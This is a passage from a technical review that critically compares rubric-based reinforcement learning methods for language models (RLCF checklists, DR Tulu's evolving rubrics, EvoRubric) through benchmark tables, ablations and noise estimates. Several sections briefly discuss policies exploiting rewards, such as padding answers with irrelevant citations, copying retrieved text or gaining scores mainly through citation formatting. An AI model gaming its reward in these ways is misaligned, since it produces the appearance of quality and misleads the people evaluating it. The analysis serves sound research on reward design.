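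RLCF is the only method that improved on all five benchmarks, but its IFEval gain is 1.3 points. With 541 prompts, the sampling error on a single accuracy near 75% is about 1.9 points, although two models tested on the same prompts share some of that error. Viswanathan and colleagues also describe moderate variance on IFEval. In their conference version, they add that RLCF improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen policies.

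### Checklists written with and without sample answers

The choice between direct and candidate-based checklists clearly affected results on two of the three constraint tests. AI Judge appears here again because it had as little information as the writer of a direct checklist.

| Training | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| RLCF, direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
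| RLCF, candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

The published IFEval average for direct checklists is 76.9, but the four component scores average 75.8. Both are below the starting model's 77.3, so direct checklists did not improve the policy on every benchmark.

Candidate-based checklists beat direct ones by 2.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on FollowBench. Reading sample answers therefore seems to help even though these checklists never change during training. This is relevant to evolving rubrics, whose writers also read answers. However, Viswanathan and colleagues mention importance weights only for the candidate-based method, so the two methods may also weight items differently.

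It is less clear why the candidate-based checklists are better. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they covered more of what mattered than the direct checklists (82.0 against 74.0) and more often kept each item to a single requirement (90.0 against 68.0). But across all 500 InFoBench instructions, GPT-4o rated the direct checklists more comprehensive (69.2 against 64.8), although it still preferred the candidate-based ones overall.

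The fairest test of per-question criteria against a generic rubric compares direct checklists with AI Judge, because the same model grades in both and neither uses sample answers or a reference. The checklists lead by 8.2 points on InFoBench, 2.5 on FollowBench and less than one on IFEval. But they also benefit from verifier programs and from getting 25 grades for each item, while AI Judge gets 25 for the whole answer.

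The extra grading probably doesn't explain the InFoBench result. RLCF did about as well on InFoBench with five grades per checklist item as with 25, and at five grades per item, a five-item checklist needs no more judgments than AI Judge. On FollowBench, fewer grades gave less consistent gains. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 grades per item and 40 hours with five.

### The verifier programs

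Removing the verifier programs lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8, and removing the model's grades instead lowered it to 73.6. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the two work more consistently together.

The breakdown by type of constraint makes that conclusion doubtful. The programs check form, such as keywords and punctuation, yet without them the score on format constraints was higher (68.7 against 64.0) and the score on content constraints, which they can hardly check, was lower (55.2 against 66.4). The content scores move in steps of 0.8, which suggests 125 prompts, so the drop in that score is about 14 prompts. Random variation between training runs could account for much of it.

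The programs also seem to have hurt performance when training began from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Without them, the policy scored 55.3 on FollowBench instead of 51.7, and 23.1 on Arena-Hard instead of 19.4. Training the model to imitate WildChat answers gave 55.8 on FollowBench, higher than either version of RLCF. On this evidence, the checklists matter more than the programs.

### When the test resembles the checklist

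InFoBench splits an instruction into requirements and counts how many the answer meets, which is almost what an RLCF checklist does in training. For example, when a WildChat user asks for a sentence with the word "dense", the first checklist item is whether the text contains that word. FollowBench and IFEval also test stated constraints, and IFEval checks them with programs. Because all three benchmarks score stated requirements, they favour checklists over rewards that also weigh other qualities. Direct checklists had their largest lead over AI Judge on InFoBench, whose scoring is most like theirs.

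*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a test that didn't involve training a policy. A model chose the better of two answers, with or without a rubric written for the prompt. The rubric raised accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of precise instruction following and from 72.9% to 82.2% on pairs based on InFoBench. On HelpSteer3, a set of general preferences, it added only 1.1 points, and on ordinary chat it lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%. But it added 8.0 points on harder chat pairs, so rubrics can help with more than explicit constraints. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, apparently wrote the rubrics, so some of the gains may reflect its abilities.

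The objection mostly does not apply to the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval results, because there the judge compares whole answers and the requests are naturalistic. Both benchmarks are scored with and without controls for style or length, and RLCF beats AI Judge on all four measures, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Without the controls, RLCF also leads UltraFeedback, the other generic rubric, by 1.8 points on Arena-Hard and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. With them, its lead on Arena-Hard shrinks to 0.5, and UltraFeedback is ahead by 1.6 on AlpacaEval. The Skywork reward model beats RLCF on all four measures, so the claim in the paper's title holds mainly for tests of constraints.

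Even on InFoBench, the design of the generic rubric mattered about as much as the choice between generic and per-question criteria. UltraFeedback beat AI Judge by 3.9 points, though both used the same 72-billion-parameter model as judge, and RLCF beat UltraFeedback by 4.1. If RLCF had been compared only with AI Judge, per-question criteria would have seemed about twice as valuable.

The objection also only partly applies to the finding that candidate-based checklists do better than direct ones. Both kinds restate the instruction, so their resemblance to the tests can't by itself explain the difference. But Viswanathan and colleagues compared them only on constraint tests, and the difference might be smaller on general requests.

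### What carries over to research and health answers

A research question usually includes few of the requirements for a good answer. One published example is a question about how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The answer is checked for five things: whether it explains the effects, flows logically, covers several effects, leaves out irrelevant information and is concise. No item contains a fact about dyspraxia, so an answer full of invented effects could pass all five. The items on flow, relevance and concision would suit almost any question, and they account for 240 of the total weight of 420. For this kind of question, a per-instruction checklist can be close to a generic rubric.

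RLCF's improvement in covering every part of a complicated request is the gain most likely to carry over to research questions, which often have several parts. RLCF raised the score on FollowBench's content constraints from 60.0 to 66.4. These constraints narrow an open question, for instance by asking the writer to consider inflation as well. However, the gain amounts to about eight prompts, and it disappeared when Viswanathan and colleagues removed the verifier programs.

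Checklists also raise a safety problem for health questions, because a checklist drawn from a request tends to reward answers that grant it. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of how well a reward identifies the better of two answers, checklist scores were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork's. The model card for Carnegie Mellon University's released policy, *qwen2.5 rlcf*, reports that training modestly reduced refusals of unsafe requests and considerably reduced refusals of safe ones. Fewer needless refusals would help people with medical questions, but a checklist for the warfarin question would need an item about bleeding, which the user never mentioned.

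Liu and colleagues separate "hard rules" stated in the prompt from "principles", the unstated qualities of a good answer. They find the principles by showing the rubric writer a preferred and a rejected answer and asking what distinguishes them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the rubric writer, rewarding it when its criteria lead a judge to choose the preferred answer. Both methods need someone who already knows which answer is better, and for a specialist question that person needs the subject knowledge missing from the dyspraxia checklist.

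## DR Tulu: generic, closed-book and search-based rubrics

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes how Shao and colleagues, from the University of Washington, Ai2 and several other institutions, trained DR Tulu-8B, a model that searches the web and the scientific literature and then writes a report with citations. They posted the paper in November 2025 and presented a revised version at ICML 2026. In training, they used a search engine to supply some of the subject knowledge that a checklist written from the question alone lacks. They focus on criteria added during training, but they also compared three kinds of static rubric: generic, closed-book and search-based.

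### The system and its training

At each step, DR Tulu reasons in writing, calls a tool or writes its final answer. Its tools are a Google search, a search for passages in scientific papers, and a browser that opens a web page. It can make up to ten tool calls per question, and it sees the text that each tool returns before it takes the next step. In the final answer, it attaches the identifier of a retrieved passage to each claim that needs support.

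Qwen3-8B with these tools but no further training averaged 31.9 over the four benchmarks. Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 worked examples from stronger systems, including GPT-5, which raised the average to 53.9. They then ran GRPO for 4,000 steps over 70 days, and the average rose to 65.6. Imitating stronger systems therefore contributed almost twice as many points as reinforcement learning. (The four scores listed for the SFT checkpoint actually average 54.5, so the gain from reinforcement learning may be slightly smaller than the published averages imply.)

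Most of the reward in the second stage comes from rubrics. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a search-based rubric for each question from the top ten search results. Its instructions asked for at least five detailed requirements, each tied to a retrieved passage. Three further rewards, with small weights, cover other behaviour:

- The format reward gives 0.5 for marking the final answer, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search query.
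- The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, up to a maximum of 1.
- The citation reward depends on whether the cited passages support the claims.

### Three static rubrics after 500 steps

To compare static rubrics, Shao and colleagues left out the criteria added during training. Each model in the comparison started from the same intermediate SFT checkpoint and trained for 500 steps, an eighth of the full run. All the training questions came from OpenScholar, a project on answering questions from the scientific literature. The full run also used Search Arena, a collection of people's queries to chatbots with web search.

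In the table, the last column is the mean of HealthBench, ResearchQA and DRB.

| Training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DRB | Average | Without SQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 | 48.5 |
| Generic rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Closed-book rubrics | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
| Search-based rubrics | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 48.0 |

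Search-based rubrics raised the four-benchmark average by 2.0 points, closed-book rubrics by 0.9 and the generic rubric by 0.1. These gains come entirely from SQAv2, where every arm gained at least 7.2 points. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, every arm lost points, but search-based rubrics lost only 0.5, compared with 2.2 for closed-book rubrics and 2.3 for the generic rubric. Of the nine individual scores on those benchmarks, only the search-based arm's HealthBench score rose, by 0.4 points.

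The arms may have stopped too early. In the full run, the policy at first searched less and wrote shorter outputs, but both trends later reversed. Shao and colleagues also report that some benchmark scores that looked flat at first, such as DRB's, improved with longer training. By the end of the full run, HealthBench had risen from 38.1 to about 54, ResearchQA from 68.5 to about 76 and DRB from 39.0 to about 45. The training questions may also matter, since a policy trained only on scientific literature is unlikely to get better at health conversations. In a separate 650-step run from a different checkpoint, search-based rubrics alone raised HealthBench by 5.0 points, so static rubrics don't inevitably cause the losses in the table.

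Shao and colleagues write that the generic rubric "underperforms the SFT baseline". It does on three of the four benchmarks, but its average is 0.1 points higher. The claim fits the first version of the paper better, where the generic arm averaged 53.9 and the SFT baseline 55.0. The revised version raised the generic arm's DRB score from 34.1 to 37.5 and the closed-book arm's ResearchQA score from 65.0 to 66.6, and lowered the SFT baseline's ResearchQA score from 69.6 to 68.6. The 3.4-point change in the DRB score is larger than most of the gaps between arms.

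Closed-book rubrics are 0.4 points ahead of search-based rubrics on SQAv2 and only 0.3 points behind on ResearchQA, although DR Tulu says that search-based rubrics "consistently outperform" generic and closed-book rubrics.

### Where the SQAv2 gains come from

SQAv2 is the benchmark closest to the training questions, and half of its score measures citations. The citation reward in training measures nearly the same thing. The training grader splits an answer into claims and gives each one a recall score *r* and a precision score *p*. Recall is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 otherwise. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The reward is

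$$r_{\text{cit}}=0.6\,\overline{F_1}+0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

The bar denotes an average over all claims, and *R*<sub>fmt</sub> is the share of cited identifiers that belong to a passage the model retrieved.

Suppose an answer makes three claims. The first has full support from a relevant passage, so its *F*₁ is 1. The second has partial support, which gives 0.67, and the third needs a citation but has none, which gives 0. The average is 0.56. If both cited identifiers are genuine, the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4, or 0.73, and more than half of that is the 0.4 for citing passages that exist.

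Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off in their ablations only after 650 steps, so the three 500-step arms presumably had it throughout. It may explain why even the generic arm gained 7.2 points on SQAv2. A rise of 14.4 points on each of the two citation measures would produce that gain with no change in content. In the full run, the citation measures rose by more than that:

| SQAv2 measure | SFT checkpoint | After full run | Change | Contribution to SQAv2 gain |
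|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric coverage | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 | 2.75 |
| Answer precision | 91.0 | 98.8 | +7.8 | 1.95 |
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 | +25.2 | 6.30 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 | +20.0 | 5.00 |

Improvements in citation precision and recall account for 11.3 of the 16.0 points gained on SQAv2, and for about 2.8 points, roughly a quarter, of the rise in the four-benchmark average. The policy learned more than how to cite, since its answers also covered more of the key points on SQAv2 and its DRB score for depth rose from 35.3 to 44.5.

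Citations matter even more in the comparison with other systems. DR Tulu's average is 15.6 points above that of Tongyi Deep Research, the best earlier open system. Tongyi's answers cover nearly as many of SQAv2's key points as DR Tulu's (89.5 against 92.4), but they contain no citations. If SQAv2 gives answers without citations a zero on each citation measure, the lack of citations accounts for about 10 of the 15.6 points.

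Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting one training run at step 650 and continuing to step 1,300 with the reward in one branch and without it in the other. The branch without the reward averaged 61.2 and scored 86.7 on SQAv2, compared with 60.6 and 86.4 for the branch with it. The researchers conclude that the rubric reward drives the gains, not the smaller rewards.

The split came too late to support that conclusion. In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off at step 650 because it had converged and was slow to compute. Both branches therefore started from a policy that had already gained what it could from the reward. By step 1,000, the main run had gained 13.5 of its eventual 16.0 points on SQAv2, and the citation reward had been active for the first 650 of those steps. The test does show that the policy can keep citing well for another 650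 steps without the reward. In the main run, however, citation performance later dropped, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350.

Two more arms would answer the question. One would train from the SFT checkpoint with no citation reward at any step. The other would keep the citation, search and format rewards but replace the rubric score with a random number. Shao and colleagues did train a policy on "purely random rewards", which did worse than rubric training, but that description suggests they also removed the smaller rewards.

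### What the generic arm was

The generic rubric consists of four broad criteria from the evaluation of WebThinker, an earlier research agent:

- The report covers the subject as comprehensively as possible.
- It discusses each section thoroughly.
- It contains few factual errors.
- It stays focused on the topic.

The grader judges these four criteria together in one prompt and returns a single score of 0, 1 or 2, which the training program halves. The per-question arms use a separate prompt for each criterion. A per-question rubric with five equally weighted criteria can therefore give eleven different scores, while the generic rubric can give only three. This means the generic arm differs from the others both in how specific its criteria are and in how many checks the grader makes.

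Ties are therefore likely, as with the fixed list in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but here the smaller rewards can break them. These rewards can still have a large effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels their small weights. The policy then learns mostly to cite, search and follow the format when a group is tied. That would fit the generic arm's results, which are higher on SQAv2 and lower on the other three benchmarks.

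The closed-book arm complicates this explanation. Its rubrics had separate checks and question-specific criteria, yet its average without SQAv2 was 46.3, almost the same as the generic arm's 46.2. Outside SQAv2, neither the additional checks nor the question-specific criteria seem to have helped in the first 500 steps. On SQAv2, the closed-book arm scored 2.6 points higher than the generic arm, and either the separate checks or the question-specific criteria could be the reason. An arm with the four general criteria judged one at a time would help to distinguish their effects.

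The model trained with generic rubrics scores only 1.9 points lower on average than the one trained with search-based rubrics, and 2.2 points lower on SQAv2, compared with the 17.2-point gap in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One likely reason is that DR Tulu's SFT checkpoint could already write a full report, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* started from a base model.

### What searching adds to a rubric

If the closed-book and search-based rubric writers otherwise had the same instructions, comparing their rubrics isolates the effect of the retrieved passages. To see what the passages changed, Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o-search-preview, a model with web access, decide whether each criterion states a specific fact or only names a subject. "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" counts as assertive, while "The response should discuss benchmarks" does not. The same model then checked whether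 the asserted facts were true.

| Kind of rubric | Share of criteria asserting a specific fact | Factuality of those assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0 | – |
| Closed-book | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Search-based | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Criteria added during training | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Search results made criteria about two and a half times as likely to assert a fact. They improved accuracy much less, which was already high in closed-book rubrics. Multiplying the two columns suggests that only one or two criteria in a hundred assert something false in either kind of rubric. The true share may be higher, because the checker had instructions not to penalize claims it couldn't verify. Still, the main weakness of closed-book rubrics in this audit is vagueness, as in the dyspraxia checklist.

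The audit doesn't measure whether a good answer needs the facts in question. A criterion that requires benchmarks A and B penalizes an answer that discusses C and D, even if those are just as relevant. This is a particular risk for search-based rubrics, because their writer may use only the ten retrieved results, and another search might have returned different ones. When Shao and colleagues repeated Google queries after a week, only about six of the top ten results were the same.

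The training results don't clearly match the audit. Search-based rubrics led closed-book ones by 3.1 points on HealthBench, 1.7 on DRB and 0.3 on ResearchQA, and trailed by 0.4 on SQAv2. If retrieved facts helped by giving the grader knowledge of the scientific literature, the largest gains should appear on the two literature benchmarks, ResearchQA and SQAv2, but those show almost no difference. Search-based rubrics trailed on SQAv2 despite having an advantage there, since their writer sorted requirements under headings such as "Answer Critical" and "Valuable", much as that benchmark does. About two-thirds of the net lead comes from HealthBench, although the training questions were unrelated to health conversations.

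The HealthBench lead is too large to come from the randomness of a single test run. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same questions with their search tools, and each question's two scores differed by an average of 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA. If those differences are roughly normal and independent, the overall scores from two test runs of one policy would typically differ by about 0.7 points over 1,000 HealthBench conversations and 0.4 over the 776 ResearchQA questions. The 3.1-point lead on HealthBench is more than four times the typical difference there, while the 0.3-point lead on ResearchQA is smaller than the typical difference. But this estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger, and the table appears to report only one run per arm.

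*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which also trained a Qwen3-8B model with GRPO, found that closed-book rubrics worked better than search-based ones, the opposite of DR Tulu's result. After 75 steps, models trained with closed-book rubrics averaged 64.8 over three benchmarks, and those trained with search-based rubrics averaged 63.3. This 1.5-point difference is slightly larger than the 1.1-point advantage for search-based rubrics in DR Tulu.

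## DR Tulu: adding criteria during training

Shao and colleagues' generic, closed-book and search-based rubrics are all complete before training begins. The full DR Tulu method starts with the search-based rubric and adds criteria throughout training, based on the policy's current outputs. Shao and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics (RLER).

### One training step

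Each question has two sets of criteria. The persistent set is the search-based rubric, which never changes. The active set starts empty and holds criteria written during training. Each step covers 32 questions, and for each of them:

1. The policy writes eight answers, searching as it goes.
2. GPT-4.1, the rubric writer, reads the question, the eight answers, the search results behind them and all existing criteria. It proposes up to five new criteria, which join the active set.
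3. GPT-4.1-mini, the training grader, checks every answer against every persistent and active criterion. GRPO then updates the policy using these scores and the smaller rewards.
4. The training program calculates the standard deviation of the eight verdicts on each active criterion. It deletes any criterion on which all eight answers got the same verdict. If more than five remain, it keeps the five with the highest standard deviations.

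The rubric writer is told to group the answers by quality, find what separates the better from the worse, and leave out anything the existing criteria already cover. A positive criterion describes a strength or a relevant finding that the rubric lacks. A negative criterion describes an active mistake, not an omission. If the rubric is already complete, the writer does not have to propose any new criteria.

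Shao and colleagues want negative criteria to stop the policy from exploiting the reward, for example by copying retrieved text word for word or padding an answer with irrelevant material. They want positive criteria to reward useful discoveries, such as a source the policy had rarely consulted. But the grader sees only the final answer, so better searching raises the rubric score only if it changes what the policy writes.

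GPT-4.1 writes the new criteria without a reference answer, so they depend on its own judgment of which of the eight answers are better. The filter in step 4 can't correct a poor judgment, because a high standard deviation shows only that the answers differ on a criterion, not that the difference matters.

The rubric for any one question changes only when that question comes up in training, roughly once every 276 steps. The full run of 4,000 steps went through the training data 14.5 times, which implies about 8,800 questions. When a question returns, its older active criteria reflect answers the policy gave hundreds of steps earlier, and only the newly written criteria reflect the policy's current answers.

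### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures in older people. The verdicts below are invented, and the persistent set has only two criteria to keep the table short. Three active criteria remain from the last time the question came up, and the rubric writer has just added four.

| Criterion | Set | Weight | Verdicts on answers 1 to 8 | Standard deviation | Outcome |
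|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports results of randomized trials | Persistent | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Kept |
| Separates vitamin D alone from vitamin D with calcium | Persistent | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Kept |
| States the doses | Active | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Compares care homes with the general population | Active | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
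| Gives absolute numbers of fractures | Active | 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.35 | Kept |
| Considers whether participants were deficient in vitamin D | New | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.48 | Kept |
| Covers the harms of high doses | New | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Pads the answer with irrelevant cited statements | New | −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Copies search results word for word | New | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | Deleted |

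With the persistent criteria alone, all eight answers would score 1.00, and GRPO would learn nothing from the rubric. With all nine criteria, the positive weights add up to 7, and the scores and advantages are:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Advantage** | +1.77 | +0.59 | +0.88 | −0.29 | +0.29 | −0.88 | −1.18 | −1.18 |

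The criterion about copying lowers answer 8's score from 0.43 to 0.29, but the program then deletes it because it has the lowest standard deviation of the six active criteria with a standard deviation above zero. With yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is highest (0.50) when a criterion splits the eight answers evenly, and its lowest nonzero value (0.33) occurs when only one answer differs from the rest. The filter therefore favours criteria that detect common differences over those that detect rare faults, however serious. On a medical question, it could delete a criterion against a dangerous recommendation that appears in one answer out of eight and keep one about absolute numbers.

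The filter also deletes a negative criterion once no answer has the fault it penalizes. The persistent set doesn't penalize faults that its writer didn't foresee, so the policy could start copying again until the rubric writer detected the copying and wrote a new criterion.

### Negative criteria and stray Python code

Shao and colleagues illustrate negative criteria with what they call a toy case study. In two runs, they trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before answering. Both runs started with a one-line rubric stating that the answer should mention the first paper that proposed RAG. The rubric stayed fixed in one run, while the rubric writer could add to it in the other.

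Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. In the published example, the code loads a file of survey responses, removes duplicates and measures how similar the responses are, so the model seems to have treated "survey" as meaning a questionnaire. In the run with evolving rubrics, the rubric writer added negative criteria about irrelevant code, and the policy eventually wrote code less often than in the run with the fixed rubric.

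The study shows that a rubric writer can detect a fault nobody anticipated and that a penalty can reduce it. It provides little evidence of how often this matters, because it covers one question with one run per arm, and the initial rubric was deliberately poor. When all eight answers mention the first RAG paper, or none do, a rubric with only that criterion scores them all the same, so GRPO has no learning signal. The fixed arm may therefore have had almost no useful reward for much of its training. The search-based rubrics in the main run have at least five detailed requirements, and an answer made of irrelevant code would fail most of them. That run also began from an SFT checkpoint that had already learned to write reports.

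### Persistent criteria with and without the additions

The main ablation compares a policy trained with both sets of criteria to one trained with the persistent set alone. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trained both arms for 650 steps from an intermediate SFT checkpoint:

| Training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
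| Persistent criteria only | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Persistent and active criteria | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

Training with the persistent criteria and the smaller rewards raised the average by 3.1 points, and adding the active criteria raised it by another 0.9. The active criteria improved scores on three benchmarks but slightly lowered the score on HealthBench. Shao and colleagues stopped these runs early to save money and predicted that the gap would widen with longer training. If these runs used the same data as the main run, each question had come up only two or three times by then, so the active set had had little time to evolve.

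The revised version of DR Tulu runs the comparison for 2,500 steps. It reports that removing the evolving criteria lowers average performance by up to 2 points and that the gap widens as training proceeds. This average covers HealthBench, SQAv2 and DRB but not ResearchQA. In the earlier experiment, the gap on the same three benchmarks was 0.8 points after 650 steps.

Shao and colleagues plot the average over training but don't tabulate the scores at each checkpoint, so the size of the gap on each benchmark is unclear. If most of the gap came from SQAv2, for instance, better citations might explain much of the gain. They mention no repeated runs and give no error bars, so each curve presumably comes from a single run.

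The graph also includes two controls, the policy without reinforcement learning and a policy trained with random rewards. Both rubric arms did better than either control. The random-reward control matters because earlier research found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The comparison with it shows that the rubrics help, but not whether they need to change during training.

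A 2-point gap would be a modest part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In the main run, the average over these three benchmarks rose from 49.8 at the SFT checkpoint to 56.0 after 1,000 steps and 62.2 after 4,000. If the evolving arm followed a similar path, it had gained between 6 and 12 points by step 2,500. The active criteria would then account for between a sixth and a third of that gain, and the persistent criteria and the smaller rewards for the rest.

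### How large a gap could chance produce?

The two GPT-4.1 test runs by Shao and colleagues, which implied about 0.7 points of noise on HealthBench, also allow a rough estimate for the smaller benchmarks. Suppose two runs differ by *d* points per question on average, over *n* questions. If the differences are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the gap between two equally good policies has a standard deviation of

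$$\sigma_{\text{gap}}=d\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

SQAv2 and DRB have only 100 questions each, so their averages are less stable. Shao and colleagues didn't measure the variation per question on these benchmarks. The estimate below assumes this variation lies between the values for ResearchQA and HealthBench.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average difference per question | Standard deviation of the gap between arms |
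|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,000 | 17.1 (measured) | 0.7 |
| ResearchQA | 776 | 9.8 (measured) | 0.4 |
| SQAv2 and DRB, each | 100 | 9.8 to 17.1 (assumed) | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Average of all four | | | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Average without ResearchQA | | | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The 0.9-point gap after 650 steps is between one and two standard deviations, so test noise alone could easily produce it. The 2-point gap is two to three standard deviations, so test noise is unlikely to explain it, at least at a checkpoint chosen in advance. But "up to 2 points" is the largest gap along the curve, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to overstate the typical one.

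These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 may vary more or less from run to run than DR Tulu does, and the true standard deviation is higher if a few questions produce very large differences. Little of the variation seems to come from the judge, since GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench answers twice and gave overall scores of 37.67 and 37.51. Most of the variation probably comes from the searches and the writing, where an early difference can change the rest of an answer.

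The paper reports two sets of scores for the final DR Tulu model, which provide a partial check on the noise estimate. On HealthBench, the model scored 52.8 in the main results, as also listed in its model card, rl-research's *DR Tulu 8B*. It scored 54.0 with the same browser in a later table comparing web browsers. The 1.2-point difference is nearly twice the estimated standard deviation, although the two tests may have used different samples of 1,000 conversations. The SQAv2 score fell from 88.3 to 87.2, while the DRB score barely changed, from 45.4 to 45.3. The average of the three was 62.2 both times. DRB scores may therefore vary less than the estimate assumes, in which case the noise in the three-benchmark average is nearer the lower end of its estimated range.

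None of this includes the variation between training runs. The closest evidence is the citation-reward test, whose two branches ended 2.0 points apart on HealthBench (42.7 with the reward, 44.7 without it). Some of that difference may be a real effect of the reward. Shao and colleagues describe the branches as comparable overall, with averages 0.6 points apart, but they count a 0.9-point gap after 650 steps as a benefit of evolving rubrics. Two runs that were separate from the first step could differ by more than these branches, which shared half of their training.

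The widening gap is some evidence for evolving rubrics, because test noise should vary from one checkpoint to the next instead of repeatedly favouring the same arm. But the gap could still be due to luck in training, because successive checkpoints come from the same run. An arm that happens to pull ahead will often stay ahead, and two runs can drift further apart for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Repeated training runs would help settle the question, and *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later compared static and evolving rubrics over three training seeds.

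### What else the evolving arm receives

Even if the 2-point gap is real, it may not come from updating the criteria. The evolving arm also has more criteria, a stronger rubric writer and more information.

Each answer can be scored on five retained active criteria and up to five new ones, in addition to the persistent criteria. For a question with five persistent criteria, this can triple the rubric to fifteen. A longer rubric allows more distinct scores and produces fewer ties, which would help GRPO even if the added criteria never changed.

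GPT-4.1-mini wrote the persistent criteria, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote the active ones. At one call per question and 32 questions per step, the evolving arm calls GPT-4.1 about 80,000 times over 2,500 steps. The static arm needs no new rubrics after training begins. Some of the gain could therefore come from using a better model to write the criteria, or from making more attempts to write good ones.

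The difference in information may matter most. The writer of the active criteria sees the results of every search behind eight answers, rather than the results of one search. The policy typically makes three or four tool calls per answer, and each question comes up about nine times over 2,500 steps, so its rubric writer may see the results of some 250 tool calls. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the policy finds and the evolving rubrics capture. If that is right, a static rubric based on a more thorough search might capture much of the same knowledge.

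One variant used Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and training grader. Because of the model's limited context length, Shao and colleagues gave the writer only the final answers, without the search results. After 1,000 steps, the policy trained this way averaged 58.3 over the four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 for the main run. This 1.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of removing the search results, because the rubric writer and grader also changed.

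Letting the model that writes a rubric read sample answers may also help, even if the rubric is never updated afterward, as seems to have happened with Viswanathan and colleagues' candidate-based checklists. In a better-matched static arm for DR Tulu, GPT-4.1 would read several groups of eight answers from the SFT checkpoint and their search results, then add ten criteria to each persistent rubric before training begins.

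## EvoRubric: static and evolving rubrics over three training seeds

DR Tulu's evolving arm had more criteria, a stronger rubric writer and more information than its static arm, and each arm apparently ran only once. *EvoRubric*, by Guan and colleagues at Alibaba (posted in May 2026, revised in October), compares static and evolving rubrics under closer control. It uses rubric writers of the same size in every arm and repeats the training with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during a run. It also adds an arm in which the rubric writer itself learns.

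### Three sources of criteria

The policies were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they answered without searching. The three main arms differ in where the criteria come from:

- **Static:** before training, the base model writes a rubric for each question, with a few examples to follow. The rubric never changes.
- **External evolving:** a separate model of the same size keeps writing new criteria during training, but nobody trains it to write better ones.
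- **EvoRubric:** the policy writes both the answers and the new criteria, and GRPO trains it on both tasks.

In the EvoRubric arm, the policy writes eight answers to a question. It then reads the question, answers and existing criteria, and proposes up to six new criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. It should propose none if the existing criteria already capture the differences between the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, grades the answers, and a memory pool stores good criteria for later use.

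In one published example, a person with diabetes asks how to store insulin. The existing rubric covers refrigeration, sunlight and a general 28-day limit after opening. Some of the policy's answers include more detail, such as that one long-acting insulin keeps for up to 56 days. The new criteria reward storage times for each type of insulin, advice to roll cloudy insulin instead of shaking it, and separate instructions for insulin pens. These facts came from the policy's own answers, so the rubric can only reward knowledge that the policy already shows some of the time.

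### Rewards for writing a criterion

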